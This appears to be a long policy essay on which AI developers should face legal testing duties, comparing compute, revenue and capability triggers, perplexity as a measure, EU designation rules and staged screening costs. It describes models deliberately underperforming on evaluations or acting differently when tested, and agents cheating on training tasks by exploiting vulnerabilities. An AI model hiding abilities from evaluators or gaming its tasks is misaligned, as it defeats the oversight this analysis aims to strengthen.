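Defenders of high thresholds can argue that small developers don't need to test for each danger, because everyone already learns of it from tests of the leading closed models, some months before open models catch up.

There is good evidence that leading open-weight models trail closed models by months in hacking ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 came out about four months apart, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

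The organisations that used Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities benefited from this kind of head start. But four months is a short time to secure the world's software, and Moonshot itself points out that older systems get little security attention, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Defenders also can't tell from the typical gap which open model will have the dangerous ability. GLM-5.2 failed every task on one of Anthropic's two tests, and its successor solved some of them a few months later. To find out whether a new model has the ability, defenders have to test that model.

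### Does another open model add risk?

A developer can also argue that its model adds little to what people can already get. Moonshot made a version of this argument for K3.1 Pro. The company aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" by releasing open weights, and it judged that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is a poor way to measure added risk, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights faces no filters, account checks or bans. An open-weight model can therefore be months behind the most capable models and still give criminals a good deal of new help.

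A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For the price of a hundred attempts with Claude, an attacker could make more than four thousand with DeepSeek.

The better comparison is with models that people can already download. Moonshot's figures suggest that releasing K3.1 Pro added little to people's ability to write exploits, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on the same exploit test, above K3.1 Pro's 81%. But AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks. Carrying out a long attack across a network is a different skill from writing one exploit with a hint and the source code, and K3.1 Pro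 could add a lot to people's ability to do it.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in June and K3 reached step 17 in July. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but if every developer justifies its release that way, open models can become very dangerous within a year.

The argument still justifies less testing for some releases. A developer that makes a minor variant of a widely used open model should be able to run a quick comparison with the original and skip further testing if the variant does no better on the hazardous tasks.

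### Can the law reach developers abroad?

Chinese companies made all eight models in the table, which is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to extend American testing duties. California might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. If the state enforced wider duties only against developers it could reach, small American developers would pay for tests while the models that prompted the rule continued to come out untested.

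This is a strong objection to a rule that relies on fines alone, but governments have other ways to influence foreign developers. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, which matters to a developer that wants European customers for its hosted service. A legislature could also regulate the companies that distribute models. Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face, which has offices and customers in the West and could withhold a new model until test results arrived. Copies would still spread through other sites, so this would delay a determined developer more than stop it.

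The Chinese government may restrict some of these capabilities itself. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reported that in October it proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and to restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The measures were still in draft, and it is unclear whether publishing a general model's weights would count as an export. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety. If the two governments could agree on a shared testing standard, it would deal with the problem far better than separate national rules.

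Evaluators don't always need legal power over a developer to test its model. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. The British and American testers finished a preliminary assessment in between. The interval for K3.1 Pro was about twelve days. Governments could test foreign models during these intervals, but a week or two is probably too short for a thorough biological evaluation. A developer could also publish the weights on the first day, which would leave no interval for testing.

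### Liability and voluntary testing

Opponents of new duties may reply that existing law already gives small developers a reason to be careful, because in many countries someone harmed by a carelessly designed product can sue its maker, whatever the maker's size.

Liability is weakest for the largest harms. A start-up with $10 million in revenue could not pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of damages beyond its assets gives it no further reason to test. A victim would also have to show which model the attacker used, which is hard when the attacker ran it on a private machine. Moonshot released K3 under a modified MIT licence, a standard software licence that disclaims the author's liability. The disclaimer may not bind a victim who never accepted the licence, but suing a foreign developer would still be slow and expensive.

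Moonshot's voluntary comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without security data is more informative than anything the American state laws would have required of it, and Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. But Moonshot chose the test, ran it and set its own standard for release, and outsiders couldn't check the result before the weights came out. Z.ai said nothing about the hazards of GLM-5.2, and that was also lawful in California.

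### Small developers and large ones with little revenue

The case for wider testing duties is much stronger for some developers below the size thresholds, such as Z.ai and the imagined start-up, that have little revenue but can raise large sums from investors. They can afford to test, and independent evaluators have found hazardous abilities in Z.ai's models.

Even some opponents of SB 53 find its treatment of such companies hard to defend. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article, holds that the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, but it also says that a frontier model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". It adds that revenue thresholds can discourage a company from growing past them, and can favour large buyers that get exempt suppliers to do the regulated work.

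A research-spending test would fix this part of the problem if the law also lowered its compute threshold. If the law replaced its revenue test with a spending test but kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, it would still miss every model in the table that has a compute estimate. Lowering the threshold but keeping the revenue test would leave Z.ai with only the basic duties.

The evidence about truly small developers is much weaker. None of the models that evaluators identified as hazardous came from a university, a hobbyist or a company with a budget like the small open-weight lab's $50 million. Small groups can remove a larger model's safeguards, but that spreads a capability somebody else built.

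Small developers may produce fewer hazardous models, or evaluators may not have looked for them. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, and CAISI also concentrates on leading releases. Neither institute would be likely to notice a weaker model from a little-known lab, even if it was unusually good at one dangerous task.

Governments could find out without passing a law, because anyone can download open weights. Each year, an institute could test a random sample of small developers' open models on the same hacking tasks it uses for leading models. If almost none approached the level of last year's closed models, the university group would be a rare exception, and a legal duty on thousands of similar groups would be hard to justify. If several did, legislators would have the evidence that Newsom lacked for his warning in 2024.

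## Measured capability as the trigger

A capability trigger makes a duty depend on what tests show a model can do. Of the triggers, it comes closest to the rules Newsom asked for in 2024, which would follow actual risk. A law that uses a capability trigger has to specify the test, the conditions for running it, the score that triggers the duty, and whose result counts.

The case for a capability trigger became stronger in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). SB 53's compute threshold can therefore miss a large company's leading models as well as small developers' low-compute ones.

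Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so the lower threshold could become outdated too. He argued that rules should also consider what a model can do.

### Three kinds of capability trigger

A law could rely on a general score, a result on one hazardous task, or the judgment of an authority.

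A general score combines many benchmarks into one number. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to mark school exams. As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

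Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model ten points higher should score about 73%. Statisticians choose the values that best fit all the known results, so they can estimate a model's capability even if it has taken only some of the tests.

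Outsiders can easily verify a released model's general score by calculating it from published results. But two organisations can get different scores for the same model. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A law would have to name one version and somebody to maintain it.

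A general score is also a poor measure of a specific danger. The university group's model would score low because it is mediocre at nearly everything except its hazardous task.

A hazardous-task trigger looks at that task directly. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The result is the difference between the two success rates:

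uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The comparison group should have access to the internet and any models people can already download. Otherwise the measured benefit of the new model will include help that was available without it.

Such trials need a lot of people. Suppose 4 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 1 of 20 without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three even if the model gave no help. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Hacking tests are much cheaper because a computer can run and mark them. The British and American institutes ran automated tests of this kind on Kimi K3.

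Some developers already use hazardous-task thresholds in their voluntary safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. In these frameworks, the developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. A law could give any of those jobs to a government institute or an independent evaluator.

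The least mechanical option is to let officials decide whether a model belongs in the regulated class, based on benchmark scores and other evidence. EU law includes this option.

### How the EU can designate a model below its threshold

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for this designation. The Commission can then ask the provider for documents or evaluate the model itself.

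Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the model's types of input and output, including unusual ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use;
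- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the fifth item is mainly about measured capability. The first three are training inputs and have the same weaknesses as the compute threshold, while the last two concern how widely people use the model. Counting registered users works badly for open-weight models, because people can download and run them without registering with the developer.

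The annex sets no minimum score and doesn't say how much each item counts. This lets the Commission respond to evidence that nobody foresaw, and it prevents developers from tuning a model to score just below a threshold. But developers also can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate their models.

A bigger limitation is the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which requires them to match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a difficult case. It was probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it is much better than V4-Pro at exploiting software flaws but well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission could argue that an open-weight model has an equivalent impact because nobody can withdraw it, but the definition fits models at the frontier better than dangerous models somewhat behind it.

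A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, so any designation should become public. As of early December 2026, the Commission had no confirmed designations of models below the threshold.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different measure of capability, perplexity, which requires no exam questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

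Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The evaluator records the probability *p* of the token that actually came next, and averages over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69. Its perplexity, *e* raised to that power, would be 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pre-training loss because developers measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

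Pachocki published log-perplexity figures that OpenAI measured on its internal source code (KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026)). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

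Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the measure a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

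They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a proposal to start negotiations doesn't need to contain a final number, but this one doesn't yet commit anyone to anything.

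Altman and Brockman want to slow development at certain points, which is a much more serious step than requiring a test. A legislature could still use the same measure, log-perplexity, and require testing of any model that scores below a set figure.

A developer that finds a better algorithm or cleaner data can reach the same perplexity with fewer operations. A perplexity threshold would still cover the resulting model, while a training compute threshold might not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the evaluation organisation METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

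### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

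| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's general capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If a law required testing for models with a loss below 0.89, it would cover GPT-4.5 and miss the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

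Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for what it can do but not a maximum. A low loss would therefore be good evidence that a model is generally capable, and a testing threshold based on loss should rarely require testing of weak models. But a higher loss would be poor evidence that a model is safe to leave untested.

His second objection is that a developer can easily make the figure worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

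A developer could also raise log-perplexity more subtly by mixing 10% random guessing into the model's predictions, spread evenly over all possible tokens. Most correct tokens would then have about nine-tenths of their former probability, which adds about −ln 0.9, or 0.11, to log-perplexity. That is more than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so anyone who always takes the model's top choice gets the same answers. A regulator with the weights could detect and undo this trick, but would also have to look for less obvious ones.

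The third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This objection matters less for a testing duty, because few companies would redesign their training to avoid a few million dollars' worth of tests, though many might to avoid a pause.

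Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the capability scores itself, but Ivanov's independent analysis supports Anthropic's first objection. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used linear regression to predict each model's ECI score from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress occurred without any improvement in perplexity.

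If the same trend continued, a model just outside a fixed perplexity threshold would score about 14 points higher after two years, roughly what the best open models gain in one year. The threshold would go out of date, though probably more slowly than a compute threshold, which also fails to account for improvements in pre-training. Ivanov cautions that his result may not apply to closed models, or to companies that have turned to post-training because of a limit on perplexity.

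Ivanov also shows how a regulator could make the measure comparable between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so a single threshold can't apply to both sets of figures. Ivanov tested every model on the same texts, all written after the models' training data cutoffs, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. His results hardly changed when he used web pages instead of code. To measure a closed model this way, an evaluator would need access to the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely provide.

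Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the results. The capability score is the most relevant of these for deciding which models to test, but it brings back all the difficulties of designing and running tests.

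### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

A capability trigger is circular if the test that activates the duty is the same test that the duty requires. If only a known result triggers the duty, a developer that suspects its model is dangerous can avoid the duty by never testing the model.

Circularity is a minor problem for a general capability score, because developers already run most of the benchmarks to advertise their models, and an evaluator can estimate the score from whichever results are available. The problem is much worse when measuring performance on a hazardous task requires a trial with hundreds of novices, because no small developer would run that trial just to find out whether the law applied.

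The best solution is to separate the two tests and use a cheap screen to decide which developers must do the expensive assessment. A law can deal with deliberate ignorance by presuming that an unscreened model has the capability, much as the EU presumes capability in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A public institute can also screen open-weight models itself, though usually only after release.

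### Results depend on how hard testers try

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, says that all governance based on capabilities relies on accurate evaluations, and warns that evaluations are not on track to fill that role. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found it.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten tries, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

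1 − 0.95^*n*

The model has a 40% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A law that applied to any model able to complete the attack "at least once" would usually miss this model if testers made ten attempts and usually cover it if they made fifty.

A model's measured capability also depends on how long it is allowed to reason. DeepSeek's V4-Pro tripled its score on a maths competition when it used maximum reasoning, so with a threshold between the two scores, the same weights would trigger testing duties at one setting but not the other.

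Testers' access also limits what they can measure. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the 2024 model of that name, inferred that Britain's institute had received only shallow access before release. It argued that testers with such access may miss dangerous abilities that users later find, because users have far more time and can apply techniques developed after the tests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

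A law can reduce these differences by fixing the number of attempts, the reasoning budget and the tools, and by requiring testers to remove the safeguards. It should also set the trigger somewhat below the dangerous level, to allow for what attackers discover later. This will cover some harmless models, but the only consequence for them is further testing. A fixed protocol may become outdated as techniques improve, so an institute should be able to update it without waiting for the legislature.

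### Models that score low on purpose

If a test score triggers legal duties, developers have a reason to keep it low. A developer could train its model to fail or refuse questions that resemble the official test while leaving the underlying ability intact. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody intended this. In either case, users could later gain access to an ability that the evaluators didn't see.

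Deliberate underperformance can look like a safety measure. Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's exploit score from 90.5% to 81%, so a trigger set at 85% would not have applied to the released model. That is partly desirable, because Moonshot would have benefited from a real reduction in a hazardous skill, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model from testing.

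Evaluators can tell whether an ability has been removed or only hidden by training a copy of the model on a few similar tasks and testing it again. If a little training brings back a high score, the ability was probably still there, and an attacker with the weights could recover it just as easily. This method can fail if the model resists the training or the evaluators use the wrong examples, but it makes simple concealment much harder.

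Secret, frequently changed questions also help, as do tests that look like ordinary work. Perplexity could serve as a cross-check, since low perplexity indicates at least a certain level of general ability. A model that predicts technical text extremely well but fails easy security tasks deserves a closer look. None of these methods can prove that a model lacks an ability, which is a good reason not to let a low score exempt it from testing permanently.

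### Benchmarks that go out of date

Benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models once those models get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam released in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and companies have largely stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

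A test that every leading model passes can still work as a trigger, because it only has to distinguish models just above the threshold from models just below it. It doesn't need to rank the ones far above. If completing a certain network attack is dangerous, for example, the test can still identify smaller models that have recently acquired the ability.

A fixed benchmark score stops identifying the frontier as models improve. A score of 85% on MMLU would have picked out the most advanced models in 2023, but many ordinary ones would reach it now. A general index handles this better, because statisticians can add harder benchmarks and retire old ones while keeping the same scale. Somebody would still have to decide whether to raise the threshold on that scale.

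Leaked questions are harder to deal with. If the questions and answers appear online, a model may memorise them and score well without having the skill. In a safety test this is a nuisance, because it causes false alarms more than missed hazards. An advertisement that used the same score would exaggerate what the model can do.

### Planning before the result is known

A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, which remains the strongest practical argument for using compute instead.

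Forecasts of capability can help. Kaplan notes that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pre-training, and Ivanov's fitted line, which uses release date as well as loss, explains 90% of the variation in finished models' scores. But reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability afterwards, as it did with o3. Forecasts are also least reliable for a single hazardous skill, which may depend on a small part of the training data.

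For tests before release, a developer could manage the uncertainty by assuming that a new model will be at least as capable as its previous one, and reserving some time and money in case it crosses the threshold. Dangers that arise during training are harder to address, because a test of the finished model comes too late. For example, V4.1-Flash's agents used recently disclosed vulnerabilities to cheat on their tasks during training.

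Developers can deal with this by testing at intervals during training, much as Moonshot tracked K3.1 Pro's growing hacking ability. The law could then apply from the first checkpoint that reaches the threshold. A developer would have only weeks' notice before its duties began, but it could pause training while it prepared.

### The four developers under a hazardous-task trigger

Suppose a law requires a full risk assessment for any model that, with its safeguards removed, does as well as the best models of a year ago on a fixed set of hacking tasks. The table compares this trigger with one set at last year's best general score.

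| Developer | Hacking-task trigger | General-score trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Established company | Almost certainly covered | Almost certainly covered |
| Funded start-up | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Small open-weight lab | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested |
| University group | Covered | Not covered |

Revenue does not affect any of these results. The start-up escapes the heavier duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but under a capability trigger it would probably have the same duties as the established company.

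The small lab shows why a capability trigger gives developers less certainty. Its model took about twice the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, which CAISI judged to be eight months behind the frontier. If the lab's methods are as good as DeepSeek's, its model could well match last year's best. If the lab trained it on little code or removed the security material, as Moonshot did, the model might fall short on hacking but still reach the general score.

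The university group's model is covered because its hazardous task, hacking, is the one on the law's list. No compute, revenue or spending trigger in the laws and bills covers this group. It is also doubtful that the Commission would designate the model, because it matches last year's best systems on only one task, and the Act compares models with the most advanced ones available.

Coverage still depends on somebody running the hacking test before the group publishes the weights. The group may have distilled the model to help students with programming and not know that it can also attack software. It could probably afford an automated test, but if the listed hazard were biological, it probably could not afford a trial with hundreds of novices. If the model were unusually good at something dangerous that the legislature had not listed, the group would have no duty to test it.

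## Testing duties that grow in stages

A law can use a cheap screen to decide which models need an expensive evaluation. Developers would have to get a model screened if it met an easily checked criterion, such as a certain amount of training compute. Most models would pass and need no further testing. The others would get a full evaluation, and only a bad result in that evaluation could affect the release. Doctors look for some cancers in a similar way, scanning many people and taking biopsies from the few whose scans look suspicious.

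Several existing laws and bills have tiers, but the tiers mostly depend on compute and money. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny. A staged law would use a much lower threshold as its filter, because crossing it would place little burden on a developer.

### Where the screening duty begins

The European Commission's figure of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models would be a natural entry threshold. The university group's model used ten times as much. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000, so most student projects would stay below the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI listed 324 models as probably above this figure. Screening them at $20,000 each would have cost about $6.5 million.

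Even a low threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, so the regulator would need the power to lower it.

A law could also cover models that meet any one of several conditions. *The role of compute thresholds* cites a 2024 draft law by Chinese scholars that singled out foundation models by compute, parameters or scale of use. A condition based on scale of use would cover a popular model that took little compute to train, but only after its release. Models trained mainly on biological data would need their own condition, as they had under President Biden's order.

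Modified copies of open models are harder to deal with because there are so many. If the original developer's screen covers the model with its safeguards removed, a copy that only lacks safeguards doesn't need another screen. The law could require new screens only for copies trained further on a listed hazard, such as writing exploits.

### What the screen contains and who runs it

Hacking is the easiest hazard to screen for, because the tests can run automatically. A biological screen would have to rely on written questions about the difficult steps in making a weapon. These test what a model knows but not whether a novice could use its help in a laboratory, so a model that did well on them would move on to a trial with novices.

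The developer could run the screen itself, which would be quick and would keep the weights private until release, but it would have a reason to make the model look weak. For open-weight models, a public institute can discourage this by downloading some of them after release and repeating the screen. If 200 models came out in a year, rechecking one in ten at $20,000 each would cost $400,000. Rechecking after release wouldn't keep a hazardous model from coming out, but a developer that had faked its results would risk a penalty.

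Outside evaluators are a better choice for the full evaluation, because fewer models need it and the results matter more. If the developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator may worry about losing the next contract. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

### What happens to a model that fails

Like any capability trigger, the screen should have a pass mark somewhat below the dangerous level. The regulator can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, since their only immediate consequence is another test.

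A bad result in the full evaluation needs a stronger response. The developer of a closed model could add filters and restrict access. An open-weight developer would have to remove the dangerous ability through further training, offer the model only as a hosted service, or delay the release while software companies fix the flaws the model can exploit. The regulator might reasonably let the release go ahead if people can already download an equally dangerous model.

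Evaluation deadlines also matter. If a developer can release a flagged model whenever the evaluator misses its deadline, an understaffed office will let hazardous models through. But making the developer wait until the evaluation is finished could turn understaffing into an unofficial ban. Both risks are realistic, since the EU's AI Office is already short of evaluators. One compromise would be to allow a single extension and then require the regulator to give reasons for any further delay.

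### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers release 200 open-weight models a year, of which 5 are hazardous. A full test costs $1 million and is always right. A screen costs $20,000, catches 90% of hazardous models, and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

The screen would flag 4.5 of the 5 hazardous models on average and 19.5 of the 195 harmless ones, so 24 models would need a full test. The total cost is:

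(200 × $20,000) + (24 × $1 million) = $28 million

The table compares this with a rule that requires full tests only from large developers, who make 20 of the releases, including one of the hazardous models. The table also includes a weaker screen that catches only half of the hazardous models.

| Rule | Full tests | Yearly cost | Hazardous models found | Cost per hazardous model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
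| Size rule | 20 | $20 million | 1 | $20 million |
| Screen all, catching 90% | 24 | $28 million | 4.5 | $6.2 million |
| Screen all, catching 50% | 22 | $26 million | 2.5 | $10.4 million |
| Fully test all | 200 | $200 million | 5 | $40 million |

Even the weak screen finds more than twice as many hazardous models as the size rule, for $6 million more. Most of the money in both screening schemes is spent on false alarms. If the better screen wrongly flagged 30% of harmless models instead of 10%, the scheme would need 63 full tests and cost $67 million.

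Fully testing every model finds only 0.5 more hazardous models than the better screen and costs $172 million more, or $344 million for each additional hazardous model found. The extra testing is worthwhile only if finding a hazardous model averts more than $344 million of harm on average. Screening every model is worthwhile if finding one averts more than about $6.2 million of harm.

A billion-dollar disaster would exceed both figures, but a hazardous model will probably never cause one, and a bad test result doesn't always lead anyone to prevent the harm. If a hazardous model had a one-in-ten chance of causing such a disaster, and half of the bad results led someone to prevent it, finding a hazardous model would avert $50 million of harm on average. The better screen would then be well worth its cost, but fully testing every model would not.

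The comparison with the size rule depends heavily on how many of the hazardous models come from large developers. If large developers made four of the five, the size rule would find four for $20 million, while screening would find an average of 4.5 for $28 million. Nobody knows the real proportion, because evaluators have mostly looked at leading models from well-funded companies. If most hazardous models come from such companies, a rule based on research spending, with a low enough compute threshold, might do better than the size rule in the example.

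The example also assumes that every developer complies, that the five hazardous models are equally dangerous, and that the tests look for all the hazards. It ignores any harm from delaying the 19.5 harmless models that the screen flags. And it treats the screen's error rates as known, which is probably its least realistic assumption.

### How realistic the costs are

A cost of $20,000 looks plausible for a hacking screen. AISI's July comparison of hacking ability took 350 attempts per model, which would cost about $100 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $4,400 for Claude Opus 4.5 at the prices per task AISI reported. The true cost would be higher, because those prices come from easy tasks and harder ones take longer. Removing the safeguards first might add about $1,200, Vonk's estimate for GLM-5.3. That would still leave most of the $20,000 for staff to set up the tests and check the results.

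The cost of the full test is harder to estimate. An automated hacking evaluation might cost well under $1 million, even with weeks of expert work. A biological trial with 200 novices could cost much more. If each spent 40 hours on it at $50 an hour, their pay would come to $400,000, before laboratory space, supervisors and analysis. A full test of several hazards could easily cost $3 million. At that price, the better screening scheme would cost $76 million and the size rule $60 million. Screening would still find far more hazardous models per dollar, but the burden on a developer whose harmless model was flagged would triple.

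These figures also exclude the cost of lawyers and paperwork. A small developer with no compliance staff could spend more on finding out what the law requires than on the screen.

### The burden on small developers and universities

Fixed testing costs favour large companies. The table compares the example's costs with what the four imagined developers spent on computation to train their models.

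| Developer | Training cost | Screen, as a share | Full test, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $694 million | 0.003% | 0.14% |
| Funded start-up | $278 million | 0.007% | 0.36% |
| Small open-weight lab | $28 million | 0.07% | 3.6% |
| University group | $1.4 million | 1.4% | 71% |

All four developers can afford the screen. The full test is a minor expense for the first two and a noticeable one for the small lab, but it could easily stop the university group from releasing its model. A developer with a harmless model has a 10% chance of needing the full test, so its expected testing cost is $120,000, six times the price of the screen. Small developers may be unable to pay for a full test after a false alarm, though large companies can.

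Public funding would solve most of this problem. In the example, a government could pay for every screen for $4 million a year, or the whole scheme for $28 million. It could also charge the largest developers. If ten of them shared the full $28 million, each would pay $2.8 million, about 0.4% of what the established company spent on one training run. New York's amended RAISE Act already makes large developers pay a share of its new office's running costs. It would be cheaper for the government to pay only for the full tests of developers below a certain research budget. Using a size test this way is better than using it to exempt those developers, because their models would still get tested.

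Shared test suites would also help. Designing good tests takes specialists, and 200 developers don't need to do it separately. An institute could write one suite and provide the software to run it. The institute would have to keep some questions secret, on its own servers.

A university research group earns nothing from releasing its model, so even a free screen may deter it from doing so if the forms take weeks. *The role of compute thresholds* lists sparing academic institutions as an advantage of high compute thresholds, and a low entry threshold gives up some of that advantage. A group that withheld its model could still publish its methods and results, but other groups would be unable to study the model itself. The worked example does not account for this loss. The loss would be small for the great majority of academic models if the institute ran a short automated screen for free and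 gave an answer within days.

The objection is weaker for the few that fail. If the university group's model is good at hacking, its academic origin doesn't make the weights any less useful to a criminal. The group could share them with vetted researchers instead of publishing them.

Small developers might also fear that an honest mistake would ruin them. A safe harbour protects a developer from penalties if it has followed specified steps, such as running the official screen properly and reporting the result. This gives a developer with no legal department a clear way to comply. The safe harbour shouldn't protect a developer that tuned its model to fail the screen. It also shouldn't protect one that knew of a danger the screen had missed, because developers would then have little reason to look beyond the official questions.

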